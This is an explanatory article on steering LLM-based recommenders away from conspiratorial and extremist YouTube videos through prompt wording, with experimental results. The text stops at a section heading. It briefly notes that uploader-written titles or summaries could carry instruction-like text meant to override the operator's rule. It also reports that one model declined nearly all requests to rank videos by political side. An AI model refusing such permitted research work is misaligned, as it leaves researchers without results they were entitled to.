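# Steering language-model recommenders away from harmful content with instructions

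## How a language model comes to rank recommendations

A recommender system is software that picks the few items a person will see from a collection too large to look through, such as YouTube videos, posts on X, films, books or news. Most recommender systems learn from people's behaviour. The classic method, collaborative filtering, recommends what people with similar histories liked. More recently, researchers have given part of the work to large language models (LLMs), the text-trained models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In an LLM recommender, such a model chooses, orders or labels the items. Its operator can steer it in ordinary language, for example by telling it to rank conspiratorial videos low. Ghasemian, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) tried this on real YouTube recommendations in *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems*.

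### Where the model sits

Large recommenders work in stages. The first, candidate generation, uses a fast, lightweight method to cut millions of items down to a short list called the candidate set. A ranking model then scores those candidates more precisely, typically by predicting whether the person will click, watch or reply. The last stage, reranking, changes the order to serve goals the score leaves out, such as variety.

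An LLM fits most easily at the end of this chain. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Tapping the Potential of Large Language Models as Recommender Systems* that a prompt cannot hold a whole catalogue and that LLMs are slower and more expensive than conventional recommenders. They also confirm earlier findings that results improve when a traditional model retrieves the candidates and an LLM reorders them. In the YouTube experiment, the LLM is only a reranker. It receives the 30 videos from YouTube's sidebar and returns the same 30 in a new order. It can move a video lower but cannot remove it or add a better one, so if 25 of the 30 are conspiratorial, all 25 remain.

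An LLM can instead run a conversational recommender, where a person types a request and refines it over several turns while the LLM calls on ordinary recommendation models to fetch items. Xu and colleagues describe two such systems, ChatRec and InteRecAgent. An LLM can also label items without ranking them. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), it tags each post with the values the post expresses, and the system then combines these labels with weights the user has set to produce the feed.

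The LLM does not have to belong to the platform. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) put a filter in the user's own browser, which did not require the platform's agreement. As The Decoder describes it, an LLM in the background checked political posts for signs such as support for political violence, and a browser extension reordered the feed accordingly.

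### What the model receives

A reranker's request is a long piece of text that a program assembles afresh for each list. In the YouTube experiment it has four parts:

- The task text, which gives the model its role and the aim of ranking candidates by how well they fit the person's recent viewing.
- The watch history: titles and summaries of up to ten recently watched videos, the latest first.
- The candidates: 30 videos with the labels CID1 to CID30, each with an identifier, a title and a summary.
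- The output format: a structured list that a program can read, with every candidate in it exactly once, no invented identifiers and no commentary.

The summaries are limited to 150 words because full transcripts would make the prompt too long. The instructions for writing them require keeping the speaker's tone and viewpoint. This matters because a neutral summary of a conspiratorial video might give the reranker no sign that the video is conspiratorial.

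Some of the more detailed rules guard against known weaknesses. Xu and colleagues found that LLMs lose track of the candidate list and may answer with something that was never on it. They also confirmed that a model must be told explicitly which history items are recent, even when they are listed in chronological order, and that a candidate's position in the prompt can bias the result.

The model does all this zero-shot, meaning from instructions alone, without worked examples or further training. In the evidence Xu and colleagues gathered up to early 2025, LLMs without fine-tuning (further training on recommendation data) were less accurate than fully trained recommenders, while fine-tuned LLMs could be more accurate. However, zero-shot use lets the operator change the policy on harmful content quickly by editing a paragraph, whereas a trained ranker might need new labels and another round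 of training.

The request to the model mixes text from people with very different levels of authority. The operator writes the system instruction, which contains the task text and output rules and applies to every user. A user request is what one person types for their own list, such as "less politics tonight". The YouTube experiment doesn't include user requests, so viewers influence the ranking only through what they watched. Item text consists of titles, transcripts and summaries. Uploaders write the titles and speak the words in the transcripts, and they have an interest in how their videos are ranked. All of this text reaches the model as words in a prompt. Software can enforce a rule such as "never show items with this tag", but a rule written in a prompt works only as far as the model gives it more weight than the rest of the text.

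### Three ways to ask for a ranking

Take an invented viewer who has just watched a report on vote-counting machines and a debate about postal voting. There are three candidates. A explains how a county audits its ballots, B asserts that a secret group fixed the count, and C is a panel on postal voting rules. An operator can put the question to the model in any of these forms:

| Method | Question for the model | Possible answer | Model calls for 30 candidates |
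| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Item by item (pointwise) | Does B suit this viewer? Answer yes or no. | Yes | 30 |
| Pairwise | Which suits this viewer better, A or B? | B | 435, if every pair meets once |
| Listwise | Put A, B and C in order, most suitable first. | B, A, C | 1 |

A yes-or-no answer cannot rank items that all receive a "yes", so pointwise methods need a finer score. *A Comparative Reproducibility Study of Jev and Leading Reranking Models* (2026) describes one early solution, which sorts items by the probability the model assigns to the word "yes". With pairwise methods, a program has to combine the separate verdicts into one order, for instance by counting how often each item wins. The same study describes a compromise called setwise ranking, in which the model picks the best item from a small group and a sorting algorithm builds the full list from repeated picks.

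Pairwise ranking takes many more calls and much more time than listwise ranking. *Solver-Independent Automated Problem Formulation via LLMs for High-Cost Simulation-Driven Design* (2025) compared the two in engineering design, not recommendation. Ranking 15 items pairwise took 105 calls and 2,544.8 seconds. One listwise call took 97.66 seconds, and its order agreed with the reference ranking about equally well (a correlation of 0.8643 against 0.8536). A list of 30 would need roughly four times as many pairs.

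The choice of ranking method also affects what an instruction can accomplish. As *RLPO* (2026) points out, a pointwise method assesses each item in isolation and so misses redundancy among the top results. A model that sees one video per call can follow "Put extreme material low", but it can't judge whether the list as a whole follows "Show a range of viewpoints". The YouTube experiment, whose instruction includes both aims, uses the listwise form.

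### Why the order matters

People often see only the top of a list. In *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*, Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023) studied the YouTube homepage, where a visitor typically saw eight videos before scrolling. An item in twentieth place is still available, but people won't see it on most visits.

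Ghasemian and colleagues put this into a formula. When they measure exposure to problematic content, their label for videos classified as conspiratorial or extremist, each place in the list counts for 0.9 of the place above it:

$$\psi_{\text{rec}} = \frac{\sum_{r=1}^{N} 0.9^{\,r-1} h_r}{\sum_{r=1}^{N} 0.9^{\,r-1}}$$

Here $r$ is the place in the list, $N$ is the number of candidates, and $h_r$ is 1 if the video in that place is problematic and 0 if not. In a list of 30, the top five places carry about 43 percent of the total weight and the last place about half of one percent, so a problematic video that falls from first to last loses about 95 percent of its weighted exposure without leaving the list. The figure 0.9 is a modelling choice, not a measurement of viewers' attention, and a steeper or flatter decay would change these numbers. But reordering is only worth doing if exposure declines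 down the list in some such way.

### Do existing platforms push people toward extremes?

The evidence is mixed on whether ordinary recommenders steadily move people toward extreme content, partly because studies compare the recommender with different baselines. The case for intervening would be simplest if recommenders did have this effect.

Haroon and colleagues trained 100,000 automated accounts on YouTube, each on 100 videos from one of five political leanings. The top homepage recommendation matched the account's leaning in 58.0 percent of cases for very-left accounts and 65.5 percent for very-right ones. The accounts then followed the "up next" recommendations for up to 20 videos. On a scale from −1 (very left) to +1 (very right), the average slant of like-minded videos for the very-right accounts rose from 0.77 to 0.79, a statistically significant but tiny increase. Channels that earlier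 researchers had listed as conspiratorial, radical or otherwise problematic made up a growing share of recommendations as the accounts followed more of them, and the growth was strongest for very-right accounts. That share never passed 2.5 percent, but over 32 percent of the accounts encountered such a channel at least once.

An automated account cannot show what a real person would have watched anyway. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) addressed this problem in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*. They used 125 real viewing histories, deliberately over-representing heavy far-right viewers. For each history, four bots watched the same 60 videos. One bot then watched the person's actual next 60 videos, while the others followed mechanical rules, such as always taking the top sidebar recommendation. On average, the rule-following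 bots watched less partisan content than the person did, and the difference was largest for the most partisan viewers. In a further experiment, bots with a far-right history switched to moderate videos. Far-right recommendations nearly disappeared from the sidebar within about 30 videos but persisted longer on the homepage.

This conflicts less than it seems to with the audit by Haroon and colleagues, because a recommender can lean toward a person's politics and still be milder than that person's own choices. They found that recommendations leaned the same way as the training videos, but less strongly. The slope relating the two was 0.58 for the top homepage item and 0.36 for the first eight, where 1 would be a perfect match.

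*Echo Chambers, Rabbit Holes, and Algorithmic Bias* (Brown, Bisbee and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,639 real users on their own accounts in fall 2020. Some clicked whatever interested them, while others had to follow a fixed rule, such as always taking the second recommendation. Republicans got somewhat more conservative recommendations than other users, but only when they chose for themselves. The current video strongly predicted the slant of the next recommendations. As people went on, the range of recommendations narrowed toward moderately conservative content for everyone, rather than toward each side's extreme. The study used a convenience sample and observed single sessions, so it could not detect slow change over months.

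In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 715 US users of X about their values and compared the answers with the values expressed in their feeds in September and October 2024. Posts from accounts that people followed matched their stated values fairly well (an average rank correlation of 0.302). The posts that X's algorithm was more likely to amplify correlated negatively with those values (−0.150), more strongly for Democrats (−0.229) than for Republicans (−0.041). The researchers suggest that people reply to posts that annoy them, and that the algorithm, which weights replies heavily, learns to show them more of those posts. The data fit this explanation but do not establish it. The study also did not measure how extreme the posts were, and a mainstream post can still offend someone's values.

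Whether any of this changes minds is even less settled. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) switched X users between the algorithmic and chronological feeds. According to Nature Asia, people who moved onto the algorithmic feed adopted more conservative policy priorities, while moving off it had little effect. The title of another experiment, on YouTube-style recommendations, states its result: *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*.

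### Why an operator would add an instruction

None of these audits tested an LLM reranker, so favorable findings about YouTube's own ranking do not carry over to one. If YouTube's system does make what heavy partisan viewers see more moderate, that effect comes from a ranking process whose objectives outsiders cannot observe. An operator who adds an LLM to rerank YouTube's recommendations and asks it only to match the watch history may undo that effect.

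In the example above, B came first because it is about vote counting, as was the viewer's last video. B would be an even better match for someone whose history is full of stolen-election videos. A personalization prompt only instructs the model to fit the ranking to the watch history, so it gives the model no reason to treat an interest in conspiracy theories differently from an interest in cooking. Ghasemian and colleagues found that such a prompt raised problematic videos in the rankings of two of the three models they tried.

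Viewing and clicking are imperfect evidence of what people like, as the X study suggests, so the argument that people are entitled to what they like does not by itself justify ranking by engagement. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) also found that Twitter's engagement ranking amplified hostile posts about political opponents compared with a chronological feed, and that users did not prefer the political tweets it selected. Ranking by what people say they want reduced the hostility but may have reinforced echo chambers. An operator who switches from clicks to stated preferences therefore still has to decide how to treat extreme or one-sided material. With an LLM reranker, the operator can write that decision into the task text in a few sentences.

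## Wording the instruction: demote, exclude or diversify

Ghasemian and colleagues built their constrained prompt from the personalization prompt by adding four sentences and replacing another with a longer one. These five sentences total about 90 words. The role, watch history, 30 candidates, output format and remaining rules are the same in both prompts, so any consistent difference between the two rankings must come from those five sentences.

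### The added sentences

Three of them form a paragraph directly after the task description. The other two belong to the rule on ordering the videos, much further down. In the order in which the model reads them:

- "Whenever possible", the ranking should include ideologically diverse viewpoints, for example liberal, centrist and conservative ones.
- The model should "not promote" content that is conspiratorial, extremist or widely known to contain misinformation.
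- It should diversify only across "legitimate and fact-based viewpoints". Without this limit, a model might raise a conspiratorial video because it offers the viewer an unfamiliar perspective.
- Among similarly relevant videos, it should prefer an order that shows the viewer a range of legitimate perspectives.
- "Less relevant or potentially harmful or conspiratorial content" belongs toward the end of the list, "even if it seems superficially related" to what the person watched.

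Only the last sentence specifies where to rank harmful videos. "Promote" is ambiguous when the model has to return all 30 videos. It could mean ranking a video higher than YouTube did, putting it in the top few, or putting it anywhere but last. The researchers don't tell the model whether the labels CID1 to CID30 follow YouTube's order, so it can't reliably apply the first meaning.

The two sentences about harm also differ in scope. The ban on promotion names conspiratorial, extremist and misinforming content, while the placement rule names conspiratorial and "potentially harmful" content. An extremist video goes to the end only if the model counts it as potentially harmful. It presumably will, but the phrase could also cover a video about fasting or firearms. Nobody can tell whether naming misinformation had any effect, because the classifier that the researchers used to label videos had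 only three possible answers: conspiratorial, extremist or neither. The researchers gave the classifier short definitions but gave the reranker the terms without definitions. The classifier was to call a video conspiratorial, for example, if it promotes or strongly suggests a conspiracy theory, such as one about secret government plots.

The diversity request is also incomplete. Every valid answer contains the same 30 videos, so reordering them can only make the top of the list more diverse. The researchers measured diversity in the top ten, but the prompt doesn't specify this or any other cut-off. It is also unclear how much relevance the model should give up for variety. The opening paragraph asks for diverse viewpoints "whenever possible", but the ordering rule limits this to videos of similar relevance. A model that follows the ordering rule literally would never move a less relevant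 video up for the sake of balance.

### The inherited sentences that pull the other way

The constrained prompt keeps all the wording in favour of relevance. The researchers describe the job as ranking by fit with the recent watch history, tell the model to "prioritize the user's interests", and repeat the criterion when they introduce the candidates. The ordering rule also starts with relevance and adds that close matches, especially to recent viewing, should appear near the top. In total, the prompt has five statements for relevance and two against harmful content.

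The only guidance on which should take priority is the phrase "even if it seems superficially related", and it is narrow. If a viewer's last ten videos all claim that an election was stolen, a new video making the same claim is not superficially related to that history and may be the closest match among the 30. Read literally, the exception doesn't cover it. The models seem to have applied the exception more broadly, since the constrained prompt lowered problematic videos on all three of them, but the wording leaves this to the model. The emphasis on recent viewing adds to the problem, because it makes the pull toward conspiratorial videos strongest just after someone has watched one.

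The prompt also still requires every candidate to appear exactly once, so harmful videos and merely irrelevant ones both have to go at the bottom of the list, and it doesn't specify how to order them there. Because explanations are banned, the model can't flag doubtful cases, and the operator receives only a ranking.

*Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (2025) distinguishes hard conflicts, in which two instructions contradict each other, from soft conflicts, in which a model could in principle follow both but finds them difficult to combine. For most viewers, relevance and restraint are in soft conflict, because the model can put a few harmful videos last and rank the rest by fit. For the viewer of stolen-election videos the conflict is nearly hard, because the same videos should be ranked first for relevance and last for restraint. The paper found that soft conflicts contribute to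 lower compliance when a prompt contains many instructions. *ConInstruct* (2025) found that adding a directly conflicting constraint significantly reduced how often models met the original ones. Neither paper tested recommendation, but their results suggest that a restraint clause reduces relevance somewhat, as it did on YouTube.

### Six videos under three wordings

The invented viewer from the earlier example has watched a debate about postal voting and then a report on vote-counting machines. This time there are six candidates for recommendation. Their scores are also invented, and a real reranker would have to estimate them from titles and summaries.

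| Video | Relevance (0 to 10) | Harm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A. How a county audits its ballots | 8 | None |
| B. A secret group fixed the count | 10 | Clear: it promotes a conspiracy theory |
| C. A mostly liberal panel on postal voting rules | 7 | None |
| D. A conservative host wants to end postal voting and cites a disputed fraud figure | 7 | Doubtful |
| E. A liberal journalist debunks the theory in B, with long clips of its supporters | 9 | None, but the summary resembles that of B |
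| F. How to bake bread | 1 | None |

Besides the two prompts from the YouTube study, suppose an operator writes a strict safety-first rule: "Place every video that promotes a conspiracy theory below every video that does not. Within each group, put the most relevant first." These are the orders that each wording implies if a model follows it faithfully:

| Wording | Order |
| --- | --- |
| Personalization prompt | B, E, A, then C and D level, F |
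| Constrained prompt, if the model sees D and E as legitimate | E, A, D, C, then F and B in either order |
| Constrained prompt, if the model sees D and E as potentially harmful | A, C, then B, D, E and F in any order |
| Strict safety-first rule | E, A, then C and D level, F, B |

The constrained prompt needs two rows because its wording doesn't settle the doubtful cases. If the model classifies D as a legitimate conservative viewpoint, the diversity clause breaks the tie with C in D's favour, because a liberal viewpoint is already at the top of the list. If the model classifies D as "potentially harmful" because of the disputed figure, the harm clause moves it to the bottom. The operator never sees which judgment the model made.

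Video E poses a different problem because it is harmless and useful but full of the language of the theory it attacks. The safety-first rule handles it better because of the word "promotes", provided that the summary preserves the journalist's stance. Awkwardly, the rule also ranks a bread video above one that matches the viewer's interest perfectly, and an operator who wants safety first has to accept that. Video D could become doubtful again if the host hints that officials are hiding the true figure.

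### Demote or exclude

Excluding B would only remove the last item from the safety-first order. The choice between demotion and exclusion matters more when the model is wrong. If it mistakes E for a conspiracy video, demotion leaves E at the bottom of the list, where a determined viewer can still find it, while exclusion removes E without the viewer knowing.

In *Re-ranking Using Large Language Models for Mitigating Exposure to Harmful Content*, Oak, Haroon and colleagues (2025) argue for demoting harmful items rather than deleting them. They say demotion already reduces exposure, while deletion would reduce transparency, variety of viewpoints and freedom of expression.

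This argument depends on the length of the list. In the exposure formula of Ghasemian and colleagues, each position has 0.9 times the weight of the one above it, so B accounts for 21 percent of the total weight when it is first of the six videos and 13 percent when it is last. If all six fit on one screen, the real difference may be smaller. Demotion works well in a list of 30 that people rarely scroll to the end. For a short list, an operator who considers some videos unacceptable has good reason to exclude them.

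Neither Ghasemian and colleagues nor Oak and colleagues tested exclusion, only demotion, so we can't tell from their studies how the two compare with the same model and candidates. An operator who switches to exclusion also has to drop the rule that every candidate must appear, and so loses an easy check for mistakes. Models do sometimes omit videos by accident. In a small part of the YouTube data, where the researchers needed two particular videos in each answer, GPT-4o-mini left out at least one of them in up to 5 percent of sessions, and the two newer models did so in under 1 percent.

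Older models did worse. In *Enhancing Recommendation Diversity by Re-ranking with Large Language Models*, Carraro and Bridge (2024) asked models of the GPT-3.5 generation for a top ten out of 40 or 50 titles. Some of the returned titles were invalid, so the researchers filled 2.3 percent of the places for anime and 13.1 percent for books with random candidates. In a system that excludes harmful items, the same repair could put back a video that the model had deliberately removed. To prevent this, an operator could have the model return the excluded identifiers in a second list, so that software can check that the two lists together account for every candidate.

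### Name, define or illustrate the harm

An operator can name the harm ("conspiratorial"), define it, or show the model examples. A definition should make borderline decisions more consistent. Where E ends up depends on whether the operator writes "promotes", "contains" or "discusses" a conspiracy theory. Examples should help when a definition is hard to write, though they may also make the model focus too narrowly on cases that resemble them.

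Oak and colleagues compared all three and found that definitions and examples both worked better than the word "harmful" alone. Their model judged only harm and had no watch history in its prompt, so the benefit may differ in size when the model also has to personalize recommendations. They also warn that randomly chosen examples could bias a model toward or against certain kinds of harm. Ghasemian and colleagues used only names.

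Google Cloud's *System instructions for safety* recommends naming specific categories of prohibited content. Its sample instruction names twelve and explains most in a few words. The definition of hate speech is the most detailed and lists protected characteristics. Google also tells operators to try different versions, refine them and keep monitoring the output. It reports that good instructions were often more effective than safety filters in its own testing, but publishes no figures.

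This advice is for models that write text, and parts of it would fail in a reranker. "Do not generate hate speech" doesn't help a model that only copies identifiers and titles into a new order. The operator has to specify whether prohibited items go last, below a certain rank, or off the list. Google's sample also has the model give a fixed refusal whenever a prompt contains a prohibited topic. A reranker's prompt contains whatever the person watched and whatever YouTube suggested, so a viewer of political news could repeatedly get a refusal instead of a list.

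### Soft wording or a strict order

In conventional reranking software, the balance between two aims is a number. Carraro and Bridge give the usual formula for relevance and diversity. The program fills the list one place at a time, always with the candidate $i$ that scores highest on

$$f(i, RL) = \lambda \cdot \text{rel}(i) + (1-\lambda) \cdot \text{div}(i, RL)$$

Here $RL$ is the list so far, $\text{rel}$ is the candidate's relevance and $\text{div}$ is the diversity it would add. At $\lambda = 1$ only relevance counts, and at $\lambda = 0$ only diversity.

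A score can penalize harm in a similar way, for example as $\text{rel}(i) - \mu \cdot \text{harm}(i)$. If B has a harm of 1 and the other five videos have 0, a penalty of $\mu = 3$ lowers B to 7, level with C and D. Only a penalty above 9 puts it below the bread video. "Ranked lower" fits either penalty, while "toward the end of the list" suggests one close to the larger. The strict safety-first rule corresponds to a penalty so large that no amount of relevance can offset it. Under a relevance-first rule, harm would only break ties, so B would stay at the top because no other video matches its relevance of 10.

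When an operator writes the balance in words, the model has to guess the number. Carraro and Bridge tested how well this works. They wrote eight versions of the goal, some asking the model to "balance relevance and diversity" (like $\lambda = 0.5$) and others to maximize diversity (like $\lambda = 0$), and ran each for 500 users on anime and 500 on books. The stronger wording should have cost more relevance. In the simplest pair of prompts, averaged over three models, it cost slightly less:

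| | Change in relevance: "balance" | Change in relevance: "maximize" | Change in diversity: "balance" | Change in diversity: "maximize" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anime | −15.9% | −14.5% | +4.7% | +5.0% |
| Books | −47.6% | −45.7% | −3.8% | −2.7% |

The figures are relative to the conventional recommender that supplied the candidates. Relevance is NDCG, a standard score that rewards relevant items near the top, and diversity is the average difference in genre between recommended items. For books, even the request to maximize diversity made the list less diverse. Today's models are far better at following instructions, so the percentages are out of date. But nobody yet knows how much further harmful content, such as a conspiratorial video, falls in the ranking when an operator replaces "whenever possible" with "always".

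A numbered priority order ought to leave less room for guessing. Ghasemian and colleagues wrote one, though for a different purpose. In a variant of the personalization prompt, they told the model to rank videos in this order:

1. Same topic as the watch history, same political side
2. Other topics, same side
3. Same topic, other side
4. Other topics, other side

The study tested the strict order on artificial lists that contained only the two middle groups. Under the instruction, videos on other topics from the viewer's own side should have ranked above videos on the same topic from the other side. The rankings followed this order for immigration and elections, but for abortion the same-topic videos still came first. GPT-5.6 Sol declined almost all of these requests. So instructing a model to follow a strict order doesn't guarantee that it will. Models might follow a safety-first order more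 reliably, because demoting conspiracy theories is closer to what developers train them to do than favouring one political side, but the study did not test one.

An operator who needs a strict order can have the model label each video and use a program to sort the videos by label, then by relevance. Some labels may still be wrong, but the program will always rank by label before relevance.

### System message or task prompt

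Chat models take the operator's standing instructions in a system message and the request at hand in a user message. Developers generally train models to follow the system message if the two conflict. In a reranker, the operator could put the harm rule in the system message and the history and candidates in the user message. This should make the rule harder to override, especially by text in a title or summary that reads like an instruction.

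Ghasemian and colleagues don't say which message role they used for their prompt. They print it as one continuous block, with the history and candidates in the middle and most of the rules after them, so they may have sent it all as a single user message. Their results therefore don't show what a system message would add.

Research on other tasks doesn't settle whether instructions work better in the system prompt or the user's message either. *Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) tested five models on writing short essays under up to 160 rules, placed in one or the other. With 160 rules, Claude Haiku and Qwen 35B followed them better in the user's message (by 6.6 and 5.1 percentage points), while Gemini Flash and Qwen 27B followed them better in the system prompt (by 8.7 and 1.8 points). Placement made no clear difference for Claude Sonnet 5. Eliav left the system prompt empty when the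 rules were in the user's message, so the experiment measured how well models follow rules in each place, not which message they follow when the two conflict.

*Position is Power* (2025) comes closer to recommendation because its models produced rankings in a resource-allocation task. The rankings changed depending on whether the same demographic information was in the system prompt or the user prompt. For every model except Claude 3.5 Haiku, putting it in the system prompt moved the ranking further from the baseline. This fits with system messages carrying more weight, but the information described people and was not a rule about harmful videos. An operator would have to test both placements with the model in use, and again after switching models.

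### One instruction or several

The constrained prompt contains roughly a dozen requirements, if one counts the format rules. In Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, 15 models wrote short texts under 1 to 12 constraints, such as avoiding a letter or using exactly three paragraphs, and a program checked each one. The share of constraints that the models met, averaged over all of them, fell gently with the number of constraints $k$:

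$$72.0\% \times 0.922^{\,k-1}$$

As constraints were added, the chance of meeting all of them at once fell much faster than the chance of meeting each one. With eight constraints, the models met each one about 41 percent of the time and all eight 5.7 percent of the time. GPT-5.5, the strongest model, met all its constraints less than half the time when given seven. Vasileva found that failures were nearly independent, so the chances roughly multiply. A model that met each of 12 requirements 95 percent of the time would meet all 12 in 54 percent of cases. The order of the constraints made almost no difference, which suggests that moving the harm clause to the top would not help much by itself.

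These numbers probably overstate the problem for a reranker. Vasileva's constraints are pass or fail and often fiddly, while a ranking can be a little less diverse than intended and still be useful. Several of the YouTube rules, such as copying identifiers correctly, are also easy for capable models to follow, and software can check them afterwards. Relevance, diversity and restraint can't easily be checked by software, and these are the demands that conflict with each other. Splitting them over separate calls would let the model deal with one at a time, but would cost more.

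Combining diversity and harm clauses also makes the YouTube result harder to interpret. Ghasemian and colleagues compared whole prompts and never tested the diversity clauses without the harm clauses. In their data, most problematic videos lean right, and the main analysis covers viewers who lean right. For these viewers, a request for liberal and centrist viewpoints would push down right-leaning videos, including some conspiratorial ones, even if the prompt didn't mention harm. Testing one prompt with only the diversity clauses and another with only the harm clauses would show how much each contributes to the effect.

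## The YouTube experiment: what one instruction changed

Ghasemian and colleagues tested the personalization prompt and the constrained prompt on the same models and the same lists of YouTube recommendations. With the constrained prompt, all three models ranked problematic videos lower than YouTube had. Their rankings also lost most of the relevance gained with the personalization prompt, but were no less relevant than YouTube's own order on the study's main measures.

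### Replayed viewing, reordered four ways

The media-monitoring company Nielsen collected the viewing data by recording US adults' desktop browsing between October 2021 and December 2022. Its records contain the videos people watched but not the recommendations beside them, so in early 2023 Hosseinmardi and colleagues had logged-in bots watch the same videos in the same order and saved up to 30 sidebar recommendations after each one. To fit months of viewing into two or three days, each bot watched a video for half as long as the person had, up to ten minutes.

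Ghasemian and colleagues cut these sequences into sessions. Each session consists of ten watched videos, the 30 candidates that YouTube then offered, and the eleventh video the person watched. The ten-video window moves forward one video at a time, producing 165,675 sessions. To ensure enough political content, the researchers kept only sessions in which at least six of the ten watched videos and five of the 30 candidates had captions and belonged to YouTube's "Politics" or "Society" categories. That left 9,848 sessions from 97 people. The summaries and labels cover only the first 10 to 12 minutes of each video, while the average video lasts about 31 minutes.

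An LLM scored each video's politics from 0 (strongly liberal) to 100 (strongly conservative), and a session's leaning was the average score of the videos watched. The main analysis uses the 5,965 sessions, from 76 people, that averaged above 60. The researchers focused on these because only 1,703 sessions leaned left, too few for stable patterns, and because most of the videos labelled problematic lean right. These viewers are unusual, because the heavy far-right group that Hosseinmardi and colleagues over-sampled accounted for only about 1 percent of the viewing histories in their data.

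Neighbouring sessions share nine of their ten watched videos, so the 5,965 sessions from 76 people contain far less information than 5,965 unrelated lists would. The researchers account for this in their confidence intervals by resampling people rather than individual sessions.

They compared four ways of ordering the same 30 videos:

- The platform baseline is YouTube's own order.
- Embedding similarity uses no prompt. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, so that texts about similar things get similar numbers. A program averages the embeddings of the watched videos, giving recent ones more weight, and puts the candidates closest to that average first.
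- The personalization prompt asks an LLM to match the watch history.
- The constrained prompt adds the request for diverse viewpoints and the rule against promoting conspiratorial or extremist videos.

The researchers ran both prompts on three models: GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller OpenAI model; GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship at the time of testing; and Qwen3.8, an open-weight model. No viewer saw the reordered lists, so the study measures what the lists would have shown people but not what people would have clicked on or come to believe.

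### Scoring a list by hand

Most of the results are AUCs. If each problematic video in a list is paired with each ordinary one, the AUC for problematic videos is the share of pairs in which the problematic video ranks higher. A random shuffle gives 0.5 on average, and 0 means that every problematic video ranks below every ordinary one.

AUC ignores how many problematic videos a list contains, and it treats a swap near the bottom like a swap at the top. The rank-weighted exposure score, in which each place counts for 0.9 of the place above, takes both into account. The researchers calculate it for the top 5, 10, 15 and so on. In a top five, the weights are 1, 0.9, 0.81, 0.729 and 0.656, which add up to 4.095. If only one of the five videos is problematic, the score is

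$$\frac{1}{4.095} = 0.24 \text{ in first place} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{0.656}{4.095} = 0.16 \text{ in fifth place.}$$

Suppose a list has five videos, and the first and fourth are problematic. Pairing each problematic video with each ordinary one gives six pairs. The first video outranks all three ordinary ones and the fourth outranks one, so the AUC is 4/6, or 0.67. The exposure is (1 + 0.729)/4.095, or 0.42. If a model moves both problematic videos to the end, the AUC falls to 0 but the exposure only to 0.34, because all five videos are still in the top five. With 30 candidates, a model can push the problematic videos out of the top five if there are at least five ordinary ones.

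### Problematic videos fell, but not to the bottom

The table gives averages for the right-leaning sessions. Lower is better in the first two numeric columns. In the other three, higher means more relevant or more diverse.

| Ordering | Problematic AUC | Top-five exposure | Semantic AUC | Topical AUC | Viewpoint diversity (bits) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| YouTube's own order | 0.48 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 1.51 |
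| Embedding similarity | 0.68 | Not reported | 0.69 | 0.63 | 1.29 |
| Personalization prompt, GPT-4o-mini | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 1.35 |
| Personalization prompt, GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 1.35 |
| Personalization prompt, Qwen3.8 | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 1.31 |
| Constrained prompt, GPT-4o-mini | 0.43 | 0.10 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 1.56 |
| Constrained prompt, GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 1.55 |
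| Constrained prompt, Qwen3.8 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 1.43 |

YouTube's top-five exposure of 0.20 means roughly one problematic video in every top-five list. With the personalization prompt, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3.8 raised this to almost two, but neither GPT-5.6 Sol's AUC nor its exposure differed clearly from YouTube's. With the constrained prompt, all three models ranked problematic videos significantly lower than YouTube did, and GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.6 Sol cut exposure to about one problematic video in every two lists.

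The AUCs are easier to picture as average places in the list. Suppose six of the 30 candidates are problematic, which is about the share that YouTube's exposure score implies for these viewers. In YouTube's order, their average place would be 16th. With the personalization prompt, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3.8 would move them up to about 13th. With the constrained prompt, they would average 17th for GPT-4o-mini, between 20th and 21st for Qwen3.8, and 22nd for GPT-5.6 Sol. If a model put all six last, as that prompt's ordering rule literally requires, their average place would be 27.5.

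Even the best result leaves many problematic videos ranked above ordinary ones. A list of six problematic and 24 ordinary videos has 144 pairs of one problematic and one ordinary video. GPT-5.6 Sol would still rank the problematic video higher in about 35 of them, compared with 62 for GPT-4o-mini and 69 for YouTube. Some of the rerankers' errors are probably due to differences between how the reranker and the classifier that labelled the videos define "problematic", rather than to the reranker failing to follow the rule.

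GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.6 Sol have the same top-five exposure despite their very different AUCs, but their top-ten exposure differs: 0.15 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.10 for GPT-5.6 Sol, against 0.21 for YouTube. These rounded figures imply that GPT-4o-mini improved on YouTube's order only in the top five. In places 6 to 10, problematic videos took up about 23 percent of the weight in both. Qwen3.8 did worse in the top five but reduced the share in places 6 to 10 to about 12 percent. On a page that shows five recommendations, GPT-4o-mini, an old, small model, would therefore do as well as GPT-5.6 Sol and better than Qwen3.8. In a long feed, it would do worst of the three.

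Sessions with more problematic videos in the watch history also had more problematic exposure in the recommendations. The correlation was 0.26 in YouTube's order and still 0.22 to 0.25 with the constrained prompt. The constrained prompt made the slope of this relationship flatter for all three models, though for Qwen3.8 the change was too small to distinguish from zero. The personalization prompt made it steeper for all three, including GPT-5.6 Sol. A model that doesn't clearly amplify problematic videos on average may therefore still do so for the people who watch the most of them.

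### Matching by similarity amplifies too

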